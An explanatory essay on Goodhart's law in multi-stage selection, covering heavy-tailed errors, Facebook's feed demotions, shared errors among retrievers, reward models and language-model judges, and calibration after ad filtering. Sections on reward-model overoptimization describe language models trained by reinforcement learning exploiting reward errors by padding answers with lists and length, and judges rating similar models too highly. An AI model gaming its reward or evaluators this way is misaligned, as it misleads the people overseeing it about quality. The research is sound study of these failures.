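An item with a score of 10 might have a value of 5 and an error of 5, or a typical value of 0 and an error of 10. If values and errors both follow a standard bell curve, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely, because a bell curve makes one deviation of 10 far rarer than two deviations of 5.

If the probability of a large error x falls only as 1/x^4, a power law, the second combination is about 17,000 times as likely as the first. With a heavy tail like this, almost all of the highest-scoring items are ordinary ones with enormous errors.

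El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove how a goal is affected by ever stricter selection on a measure equal to the goal plus an independent discrepancy. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further selection becomes useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. Which law applies depends on how far the discrepancy typically exceeds a high threshold when it exceeds it at all.

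| Discrepancy | Average overshoot past a high bar x | The goal as the cut-off rises |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | shrinks as x grows | keeps rising, if the goal is also a bell curve |
| Exponential | the same for every x | rises, then stays level, if the goal has an upper limit |
| Power law | grows in proportion to x | rises, then falls back to the pool's average, if the goal has an upper limit |

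Suppose the goal runs from 0 to 1, the cut-off is 10, and the discrepancy follows a power law with a decay power of 3.5. An item worth 0 needs a discrepancy of at least 10 to pass, while an item worth 1 needs only 9. The average overshoot past the cut-off is the required discrepancy divided by 1.5. Among the items that pass, those worth 0 therefore score about 10 + 10/1.5 = 16.7 on average, and those worth 1 score 10 + 9/1.5 = 16. A second stage that reused the first score would, on average, rank the worse items higher.

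El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for this case. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal in the whole pool, keeping a smaller share of items than sqrt(1/ρ² − 1) can be counter-productive. That threshold is about half of the items at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Kuaishou's retrieval stage keeps less than 0.01% of videos, and no realistic model comes close to the correlation the rule would require for that.

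But the rule assumes that the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy has a heavy tail, and a video feed may not meet either condition. When the goal also has a heavy tail, the result depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation among the top items approaches 1, so strict selection finds outstanding items. If the discrepancy's tail is heavier, selection can eventually do harm, but perhaps only when it is much stricter. In one of the paper's examples of this kind, the harm began only when the cut-off kept about one item in 4 million.

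They also simulate a recommender whose users grow attached to whatever it has shown them. The designers choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm using a measure that underestimates this attachment. The measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8 across the versions, yet the version that does best on the measure scores only 986 on the goal, while the best available version scores 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present this as strong evidence about real platforms, but it illustrates that a measure can correlate well with the goal across all the options and still select a poor one.

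When errors are heavy-tailed, it matters more that the second stage's errors are independent of the first's. Suppose a pool of a million items contains 100 excellent ones, which pass every stage, and each stage also passes one ordinary item in 1,000 because of a rare, large error. About 1,000 ordinary items pass stage 1, so about 9% of the remaining items are excellent. If the errors at stage 2 are independent of those at stage 1, only about one ordinary item passes both stages, and 99% of the final selection is excellent. If the same items have the same errors at both stages, all 1,000 pass again and the share stays at 9%.

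Averaging two scores was slightly better than applying them in sequence when errors followed a bell curve, but it can be much worse here. One very large error in either score may lift an item's average to the top, whereas in a cascade the item has to pass both stages.

### When errors without heavy tails still cause harm

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about keeping only the items whose score exceeds a threshold. Both assume that error is independent of value. If the error has a heavy tail and value has a sufficiently lighter one, the survivors' average value returns to the pool's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and value has no upper limit, the survivors' average value instead grows without limit.

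Whether error is independent of value matters as much as how heavy its tail is. Suppose value follows a standard normal distribution. Items with a value between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, and all other items have no error. The error averages zero at every level of value and has no heavy tail. Yet a very high score nearly always belongs to a middling item with a large positive error, because error never raises the score of an exceptional item. Above a threshold of 6, middling items outnumber exceptional ones by about 1.3 million to one.

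The survivors' average value in this example tends to 1, not to zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because among the middling items those with a value near 1 need the least luck to survive. The limit would be zero if only the items between −1 and 0 had noisy scores. Their conclusion still holds, because the average stays low in both versions, whereas independent errors would have let it grow without limit.

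Stricter selection does damage long before that limit. In the original example, a threshold of 1 keeps 37% of the items, with an average value of 0.74. A threshold of 4 keeps 1.8%, with an average value of only 0.32. A cascade could easily have this problem if its models were unreliable on one large class of mediocre items and accurate on the rest. Adding stages would help only if the new stages made different errors on that class.

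Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of the score distributions from two open reward models, which score a language model's answers. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores roughly followed a bell curve in most of these tests, though one result was ambiguous. If errors were also independent of quality, selecting hard on such scores should keep improving the answers. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true quality eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are related, but they acknowledge that a more powerful search might have found heavy tails.

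*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws a stronger conclusion from these theorems. It argues that, for general-purpose AI, the conditions for a good outcome are narrow, so harm under strong optimisation is the plausible default. It adds that nobody can locate the point where the harm begins before reaching it. The first claim goes further than the theorems, which show that both outcomes are possible but not how common either is. The second is harder to dismiss, though a platform that has some measure of value other than the score can at least tighten a cut-off in small steps and check the results.

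### Facebook's demoted posts

Facebook's penalty for harmful posts failed because some posts had extremely high feed scores. In October 2021 the *Washington Post* described the company's ranking formula, using documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the average post scored a few hundred points, but scores had no upper limit and some reached a billion or more. When Facebook judged a post harmful, it cut the score by 50 to 90%.

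Halving a post's score was a severe penalty for most Facebook posts, but it made almost no difference to the few with enormous scores. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that such a post could still appear at the top of a feed afterward. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

The made-up feed below has two harmful posts, and Facebook's systems have correctly flagged both.

| Post | Original score | Harmful posts halved | Harmful posts cut by 90% | All scores capped at 1,000, then harmful posts cut by 90% |
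|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, extreme score | 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 100 |
| Harmless | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Harmless | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Harmful, ordinary score | 250 | 125 | 25 | 25 |

The extreme post stays first under either penalty because its score is over three million times its rivals' scores. A 90% cut moves a post below a rival only if it scores less than ten times as much, and a 50% cut only if it scores less than twice as much. To bring the extreme post below 300 points, Facebook would have had to cut its score by more than 99.99997%, or apply the 90% cut seven times in a row.

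A cap works because it limits that ratio before the penalty applies, but it has to be low enough. With a cap of 1,000, a 50% penalty would leave the extreme post with 500 points, still ahead of two of the harmless ones. The extreme post falls below a typical post with 300 points only if the cap is under 600 for a 50% penalty or under 3,000 for a 90% penalty.

A penalty on rank avoids the problem. If Facebook had moved each flagged post down 200 places, a post with a billion points would have dropped as far as one with a thousand. The drop would have taken the post out of view as long as there were enough other posts to fill the places above it.

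Capping also erases real differences among the items above the cap. Kwa and colleagues describe a trading program whose reward has a ceiling and a floor, which gives it no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. Erasing these differences probably does little harm in a news feed. One post is unlikely to be worth millions of times as much to a reader as another, so most of a score of a billion must be discrepancy.

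Multipliers are one way scores can get this high. According to the DeepLearning.AI summary, Facebook weighted live video up to 600 times as heavily as other posts, and lowered the maximum to 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. With a multiplier of 600, a post that would otherwise score 300 points scores 180,000, and still has 18,000 after a 90% cut. With a multiplier of 60, it would have 1,800 after the same cut, six times its score as an ordinary post. Multipliers on the same post compound, so a formula can produce extreme scores even if no single factor looks extreme.

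People outside the company could not easily have spotted the failure. New America's *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking, but More Transparency Is Needed* criticized Facebook for not defining "demotion", which left it unclear whether a demoted post went to the bottom of the feed or only somewhere in the middle. The documents showed that a demoted post might also stay where it was.

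Most of the press coverage was about a different part of the formula, the weights on emoji reactions. The *Post*'s headline contrasted five points for anger with one for a "like". Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* called this misleading because "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" also counted five times as much as a like. Facebook had lowered the weight of "angry" to four in 2018 and to zero by the end of 2020. Reason (2021) made a similar criticism, noting that users clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times.

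The critics are right that the formula didn't single out anger for promotion. But a reaction that is rare overall can still be concentrated on a few posts, so the totals don't show which posts reached the top of people's feeds. Nieman Lab reports that Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. When the company later set the weight of "angry" to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change.

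## When stages share the same errors

Shared error is the part of proxy error that two or more stages have in common. It makes a cascade reject fewer good items but admit more bad ones. Suppose three filters, like those in the earlier example, each keep 90% of good items and admit 10% of bad ones. Going from independent to identical errors raises recall from 72.9% to 90%, but also raises the share of bad items admitted from 0.1% to 10%.

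Most real cascades fall somewhere in between. As a simple model, let the filters make the same decision about a share c of the items and independent decisions about the rest. The correlation between any two filters' errors is then also c, and

```
bad items admitted by all three = 0.1c + 0.001(1 - c)
good items kept by all three    = 0.9c + 0.729(1 - c)
```

| Correlation between errors | Bad items admitted | Good items kept |
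|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 72.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 74.6% |
| 0.3 | 3.1% | 78.0% |
| 0.8 | 8.0% | 86.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% |

A correlation of only 0.1 makes false admissions eleven times as common and raises recall by less than two percentage points. Adding more filters of the same kind doesn't restore the lost protection. With ten filters, recall would fall to 40%, and the cascade would still admit 1% of bad items because every filter makes the same mistakes on the shared tenth.

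Whether shared error does harm overall depends on how rare good items are. In a pool of a million items with 100 good ones, going from independent to identical errors saves 17 good items and admits about 99,000 more bad ones. In a pool of 1,000 where 900 are good, the same change saves 154 good items and admits ten more bad ones, which may be an acceptable tradeoff.

Shared error also hides false rejections from engineers. Suppose pre-ranking and ranking both underrate videos from new uploaders. If engineers test a looser pre-ranking cut-off, more of these videos reach the ranking model, which rejects them anyway. The test shows no improvement, so pre-ranking appears to reject nothing of value. Engineers would have to correct both stages to see a benefit.

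When an item needs only one approval, as in retrieval systems that pool several parallel searches, shared error makes false rejections more common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a similar situation in hiring. Each of twenty firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable, so not all were false rejections.

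### Where shared errors come from

Engineers often train a small pre-ranking model to reproduce the scores of the large ranking model, a method called distillation. The small model also learns the large model's systematic errors, because the scores contain them. If the ranking model overrates long videos and the small model takes video length as an input, it will learn to overrate them too. The small model can't copy errors that depend on inputs it lacks, and it adds some errors of its own.

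Stages can also share errors when engineers train them separately on the same click logs. A misleading thumbnail attracts clicks, so the log records the video as a success. A two-tower retrieval model and a large ranking network have very different designs, but both will learn to score such videos highly.

Stages can also share errors because they start from the same pretrained language model. Developers build many retrievers, re-rankers and reward models by fine-tuning a network that has already learned to predict text. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much this shared starting point matters. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size.

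The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one model picked the best of several answers, models from the same pretraining run tended to score that answer highly too, while models from other runs scored it significantly lower. Given 16 answers, two models from different runs picked different winners more than half the time. The runs differed only in random seed, so reward models that share one pretrained network probably share many errors that ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal.

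A later stage may also receive the earlier stage's errors as input. A listwise re-ranker is a language model that reads a numbered list of passages and outputs a better order. According to *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026), such models put too much weight on passages near the top of the list, where the first stage has placed the ones it scored highest. When the model omits passages from its output, a common remedy is to append them in the first stage's order.

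### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues measured shared error on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong, so that agreement on correct answers wouldn't inflate the result.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
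| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing implies. But in the Hugging Face data, agreement was also about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. A developer who combines the two best models from different companies may therefore get less diversity than expected.

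*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The human range comes from earlier research, not from these 568 questions.

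Shared errors limit the accuracy of a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. Weak models may also have lowered the vote's accuracy, so correlated errors may not explain the whole shortfall.

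### Do retrievers and re-rankers both prefer machine-written text?

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, reported a bias that could affect every stage of a search cascade. They had language models rewrite the documents in two collections without changing the meaning, then mixed the rewrites with the originals. Neural retrievers tended to rank the machine-written versions higher. This "source bias" was more severe in second-stage re-rankers, so re-ranking would make the imbalance worse.

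They suggested that the common use of pretrained language models was responsible. Text from a language model tends to have low perplexity, meaning that another language model can easily predict each next word. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) likewise concluded that retrievers built on pretrained models overrate low-perplexity text.

Later results point to the training labels instead. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared retrievers before and after fine-tuning on MS MARCO, a widely used set of search queries with passages marked as relevant. They measured preference as the difference between the retrieval scores of human and machine versions, as a percentage of the average, with positive numbers favouring human text. On a collection of scientific abstracts, Contriever went from +19.9 to −25.5 after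 fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, E5 strongly favoured machine text on one collection and human text on another, so pretraining alone doesn't produce a consistent preference. They also measured perplexity with the retriever's own network and found that it agreed with relevance barely more often than chance.

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured LLM-generated text on every dataset, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Three retrievers trained without such labels favoured it in 16 of 42 retriever-dataset pairs before fine-tuning on MS MARCO and in 38 of 42 afterwards.

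Huang and colleagues argue that passages marked as relevant differ from other passages in style as well as content. Like machine-written text, these passages are more predictable and use slightly rarer words. A retriever that learns to recognise their style will therefore also favour machine text. But predictability can be only a small part of that style, because its correlation with retrieval scores was only about −0.03 to −0.02. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by choosing irrelevant training examples with a similar style, and separately by removing the part of a passage's numerical representation that tracked the style.

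If the labels are responsible, a retriever and a re-ranker trained on MS MARCO could share the preference even if they came from different pretrained models. It is less clear whether later stages generally have it. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) scored 4,000 query–passage pairs with a re-ranker before and after a language model rewrote the passages, and found almost no change in the scores. A language-model judge didn't favour the rewrites either. They used different models from Dai and colleagues, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that labelling documents with their authorship could even make models favour those marked as human-written.

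### Judges that resemble what they judge

Developers increasingly use a language model to judge search results or answers, because human labels are expensive. If the judge makes the same errors as the ranker, it will count the ranker's mistakes as successes. Balog and colleagues measured this effect. They took the first 100 passages from a BM25 keyword search, re-ranked them in several ways, and compared human relevance labels with labels from Gemini models. They also built "oracle" rankings from the human labels, including a perfect one and versions with deliberate mistakes.

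| Ranking method | Score from human labels | Score from Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search only | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a fine-tuned language model | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Human-label order with the top and bottom results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Perfect order by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |

On 43 queries from a 2019 benchmark, the perfect ranking scores 0.145 higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash when scored with human labels, but 0.083 lower when scored by the Gemini judge. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are near the top.

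The judge had some ability to recognise a good ranking. Balog and colleagues compared its ordering of the rankings with the human ordering using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Among the oracle rankings alone, tau was 0.60 on the 2019 queries and 0.87 on a 2020 set. With the language-model rankers included, tau fell to 0.08 and 0.14. Some of the human labels may be wrong, but a judge that resembles the rankers can't establish which.

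Using a judge from outside the competition doesn't fully solve the problem. In Kim and colleagues' data, a judge marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared nine judges with 39 models and found that every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself.

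Asking the same judge again doesn't remove its systematic errors. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) studied six judges that score an answer by choosing from a list of score descriptions. Some favoured descriptions at the start of the list, and others those at the end. The researchers ranked four candidate answers per prompt twice, once using scores from the usual list order and once using scores averaged over ten orders. Across judges and datasets, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was only 0.65 to 0.85, and the top answer changed on 15 to 41% of prompts.

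Averaging over the ten orders brought the scores closer to human ratings, mainly for strongly biased judges. Asking ten times in the usual order gave only 8% of that improvement, because the judge repeated nearly the same errors. Three different orders gave 70% of it, and five gave 87%. Varying the order is an easy way to let errors that depend on order cancel out, but it doesn't affect a preference that stays the same in every order.

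### Best-of-n selection and reward-model ensembles

Best-of-n selection works like a short cascade in which a language model writes n answers and a reward model keeps one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, from 2022, was the early measurement of how this fails. To avoid the cost of human labels, it used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, and trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences. Under best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

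```
gold score = d(a - b*d)
d          = sqrt(log n - (n - 1)/n)
```

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The distance d grows slowly with n, from 1.35 for 16 answers to 3.16 for 60,000. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = a/(2b), and then falls. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. But the experiment treated the gold model as the truth, so it couldn't detect any errors that the gold model itself made about what people want.

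Eisenstein and colleagues later tested, using real human preference data, whether combining five reward models would prevent this failure. If one model overrates an answer, the other four may offset the error. In a Reddit summarisation task, they chose the best of up to 64 summaries and measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the original model.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% |
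| Five models from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

The ensembles helped, but they did not remove errors that all five members shared. Reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to earn a high reward, exposed these errors. An assistant trained for helpfulness began writing lists in about half of its answers, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data contained lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. On another task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, every member of the ensemble rewarded the change.

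Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles show uncertainty well for borderline cases but not for answers far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Training pushes the language model towards such answers. The researchers also found shared error in their evaluation, which relied mainly on a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. A different language model, not trained on those data, detected more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

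### How a preference for length builds up in a training pipeline

A developer might filter a dataset for quality, train a language model on what remains, use a reward model to choose among its answers, and measure the result with a language-model judge. A preference for long answers can enter at each of these steps.

The filter is often another language model. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) cleaned a well-known preference dataset by asking GPT-4 four times which of the two answers in each pair was better. They kept a pair only if at least three of the four verdicts agreed, then used the cleaned data to grade reward models. This removes ambiguous pairs, but if GPT-4 consistently preferred longer answers, its verdicts would still agree, and a reward model with the same preference would score higher. Liu and colleagues also compared two reward models with human ratings,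 and the one that scored well on the cleaned data agreed with people reasonably well.

A reward model can learn to prefer longer text from small differences in its training data. In the Reddit data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, yet training against the reward models doubled summary length. Language-model judges also tend to favour longer answers, as Balog and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

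In a made-up example of how the steps combine, answer quality and length are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The filter and the reward model each score an answer as its quality plus half its length, plus noise drawn separately for each score with variance 0.75. The filter keeps the better-scoring half of the data, and the model trained on that half matches its average quality and length but has the original spread. The reward model then picks the best of 16 answers from the trained model. The judge also adds half an answer's length to its quality.

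| Step | Average quality | Average length | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on the filtered data | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| After choosing the best of 16 | 1.81 | 0.91 | 2.27 |

Quality improves, but the judge overstates the gain by 25%. If engineers remove the preference for length from the filter and the reward model, average quality rises from 1.81 to 1.94, because selection no longer favours length at the expense of quality. The selected answers are now of average length, so the judge's score falls from 2.27 to 1.94, and engineers who relied on this judge would reject a change that improved the answers.

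### Evidence selection by research agents

A research agent is a language model that searches for documents, reads some, and writes a report. Its searches can share errors because each one depends on what the agent has already read. If the first document supports a claim, the agent may search for similar ones and stop before it finds evidence against the claim. Every citation in the report can then be accurate even though the evidence is one-sided.

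Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, tested this with a public research agent on 36 questions. Each question had a fixed pool of documents with scores from −1 (against the claim) to +1 (for it). The search tool listed supporting documents first in half the runs and opposing documents first in the other half. After two selections, the average score of the documents read differed by 0.58 between the two orders. By the fourth search, the agent was writing different queries in 64% of the paired runs.

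They then tried to estimate the average of the whole pool from the few documents that the agent had read. Their method predicts a score for every document in advance and corrects those predictions with what the agent found:

```
estimate = average predicted score of the pool
           + (1/K) x sum of (actual - predicted) / (N x p x s)
```

Here N is the number of documents in the pool, K is the maximum number of searches, p is the agent's chance of choosing that document, and s is its chance of having continued that far. The sum covers the documents it read. In a pool of ten, if the agent was certain to continue that far, a document it had a 50% chance of choosing gets a weight of 0.2, while one with a 2% chance gets a weight of 5. This offsets the agent's tendency to choose some documents over others. Because the corrections can be erratic when the agent reads few documents, the method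 moves the estimate part way back towards the original prediction.

The method cut the effect of document order from 0.58 to 0.07 and the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. But the advance predictions alone, which used no information from the agent's reading, had an average error of 0.24 and were unaffected by document order. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from predicting the scores of unread documents. On a set of medical review questions, the full method reduced error by only 9.2%.

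The correction also needs a known pool and a record of the agent's selection probabilities. If the agent had no chance of choosing some documents, Xiao and colleagues give a range instead of a single estimate. When those documents make up a fifth of the pool, the range is 0.4 wide on the scale from −1 to +1. If an earlier search left relevant documents out of the pool, the method couldn't correct for their absence.

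### What diversity costs and whether it helps

Eisenstein and colleagues' most effective ensemble required pretraining five language models from scratch. It also needs five reward scores per answer, so choosing the best of 16 answers takes 80 evaluations instead of 16. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less compute. Some put several small output layers on one shared network, or train several small sets of added weights for it. Others average the parameters of several reward models into one, so only one has to run. But ensembles built on a single pretrained network still share the starting point that made reward models agree on bad answers in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

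The benefit also varied by task. According to the evaluator not trained on the preference data, ensembles beat single reward models at best-of-n selection on both summaries and helpful answers. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs gave a further significant gain on summaries but not on helpful answers. When the goal was factual accuracy, ensembles of either kind helped only a little.

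Diversity may also mean accepting less accurate models, since the most accurate models tend to share the most errors. In a cascade, a more independent stage also rejects more good items that the other stages would have kept. In the three-filter model, lowering the correlation from 0.8 to 0.1 cuts false admissions from 8.0% to 1.1% but lowers recall from 87% to 75%. Designers could loosen each cut-off to recover some of the lost items, but this would require more computation in later stages.

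Human labels are a more independent check than another similar model, but they are expensive. Kim and colleagues recommend using some human labels to measure each judge's error separately for each model it evaluates. Balog and colleagues argue that language-model judges should help human assessors use their time better rather than replace them.

These experiments combined different models by averaging scores or counting votes, not by putting them in successive stages. The closest test to a cascade was an ensemble that used its members' lowest score, since an answer then exceeds a cut-off only if every member's score does. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this generally did worse than averaging, though on the summarising task it did slightly better with smaller reward models. These results don't establish how often the stages of real ranking systems make rare, very large errors on different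 items, which is when a cascade does better than averaging.

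## How filtering changes what a later score means

A score is calibrated if items scored 0.6 have the predicted outcome about 60% of the time. A filter can break calibration without any change to the model. Suppose a model scores 1,000 ads at 0.6 for their chance of a click. Half have an actual chance of 90% and half 30%, so the average is 60% and the score is calibrated. If a filter then keeps 10% of the better ads and 90% of the worse ones, the remaining 500 ads still score 0.6, but their average chance of a click is 36%.

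| True chance of a click | Ads before the filter | Ads after the filter | Expected clicks after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 50 | 45 |
| 30% | 500 | 450 | 135 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 180 |

The survivors' true click rate is 180/500, or 36%, but each still has a score of 0.6. A filter could have this effect if it favoured high bids and the advertisers with the worst ads bid the most. If the filter instead kept 90% of the better ads and 10% of the worse ones, the true rate would be 84% and the 0.6 score would be too low.

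The error is harmless in a stage that only sorts ads by this one score, but it matters when a system uses the score's actual value. A stage that requires a score of at least 0.5 would pass all 500 survivors, although their average chance of a click is far below that. An auction that multiplies the score by a bid, or a fusion formula that adds it to other predictions, would also give these ads too much weight.

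### When a score stays calibrated

Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, work out when this happens. Let Y be 1 if an item has the outcome and 0 if it doesn't, and let S be its score. The residual R = Y − S shows how far the outcome exceeded the prediction. Let A be 1 if the item survives the filter and 0 if not. Among items with the same score,

```
average R of survivors = average R of all items + Cov(R, A) / share that survives
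```

The covariance Cov(R, A) is positive if the filter tends to keep items that do better than their scores, and negative if it tends to keep items that do worse. In the example, the average residual before the filter is zero, the covariance is −0.12 and half of the ads survive. The survivors' average residual is therefore −0.12/0.5 = −0.24, so their true rate is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36.

A calibrated score stays calibrated among the survivors exactly when this covariance is zero at every score, meaning that survival gives no information about the outcome beyond what the score gives. A cut-off on the score itself meets this condition because items with the same score all pass or all fail. A filter that uses only information the model has already used fully also meets it. The filter in the example doesn't, because it separates ads that the model can't tell apart. A model with the filter's information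 would have scored those ads 0.9 and 0.3.

Cascades tend to break the condition by design, since a stage that added no information would be of little use. In the bell-curve model used earlier, where two stages score items with independent errors, halving each score makes it calibrated. Stage 1's survivors have an average true value of 1.24. Their halved first scores also average 1.24, because stage 1 selected on that score alone. Their halved second scores average only 0.62, because halving is the right correction for the whole pool, not for items that have already passed a selective test. A later score can therefore be too low after a good filter, as well as too high after a bad one.

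### Three sources of bias among survivors

Scores are rarely perfectly calibrated to begin with, so engineers need to separate the errors that a filter causes from those that were already there. Somani and colleagues sort items into bins by score and split the survivors' average residual into three parts:

```
inherited error   = sum of p x r
composition shift = sum of (q - p) x r
residual shift    = sum of q x (r' - r)
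```

Here p and q are a bin's share of the items before and after the filter, and r and r' are its average residuals before and after. A made-up two-bin example has all three kinds of error.

| Score | Share before | Share after | True rate before | True rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Before the filter, the score in the higher bin was already 0.10 too high, which makes the inherited error −0.05 (negative values mean scores are too high). The filter keeps more items from that bin, which adds a composition shift of −0.03. It also keeps the worse items within each bin, which adds a residual shift of −0.09. In total, the survivors' scores are too high by 0.17 on average.

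Recalibrating the model's output would make both values of r zero, which would remove the first two parts. The residual shift would remain because it comes from differences between items with the same score. Only a correction fitted to the survivors can remove that shift.

The optimizer's curse is a composition shift. A noisy score can be right on average across the whole pool, but a cut-off keeps the high scores, which tend to be too high. In advertising, this is usually called maximisation bias. Yewen Fan, Nian Si and Kun Zhang proposed a correction for it in 2023. According to Somani and colleagues, the correction uses unlabelled candidates and estimates of how noisy each click prediction is. Residual shift needs a different correction because it can arise even when the predictions contain no noise.

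### Calibration at Microsoft Ads

Somani and colleagues measured these errors in Microsoft's search advertising system. A model scores how likely an ad is to be relevant to a search, several filters remove ads, and an auction chooses among the rest. The researchers judged relevance by a written standard rather than by clicks, so they could label ads that the system never showed and check calibration at every stage.

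They measured expected calibration error. They divided ads into 50 equal groups by score, then averaged the absolute differences between each group's average score and its share of relevant ads. They reported the error in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

| Where they measured it | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the model's output | 156 | 185 |
| Before the auction, original score | 784 | 809 |
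| Before the auction, recalibrated score | 314 | 234 |
| Among ads shown, original score | 633 | 711 |
| Among ads shown, recalibrated score | 233 | 143 |

The filters raised the error from under two percentage points to about eight. At the top of the score range, the share of relevant ads was 6 to 24 points lower than the scores implied. On average, scores before the auction were too high by 7.3 points in one region and 7.8 in the other. Residual shift contributed 7.5 and 7.0 points, respectively. Composition shift was at most 0.2 points in either direction, so maximisation bias in this score was not the cause.

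The filters were therefore keeping ads that were worse than their scores suggested. Somani and colleagues don't identify which rule caused this, but some filters may favour ads for reasons unrelated to relevance, such as expected revenue.

They corrected the score just before the auction. Using about 500,000 labelled ads that had survived filtering in an earlier week, they fitted a curve that replaces each score with the share of ads at that score that were relevant, without reversing the order of any two scores. They left the model, the filters and the auction rules unchanged. In a 20-day trial on 5% of searches, the correction cut the error before the auction by 60% and 71%, and the error among ads shown by 63% and 80%.

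The system also showed ads less often during the trial. Coverage fell by 3.1% in one region and 9.2% in the other, mainly because irrelevant ads no longer passed the quality threshold on inflated scores. Click rates rose by 1.0% and 2.0%, and the rate at which people quickly returned from an ad fell by 1.2% and 2.4%. Revenue changed by +0.2% and −0.1%, and neither change was statistically significant. A trial of this length might not detect a small or slow loss of revenue, but the result suggests that many of the ads no longer shown had earned little.

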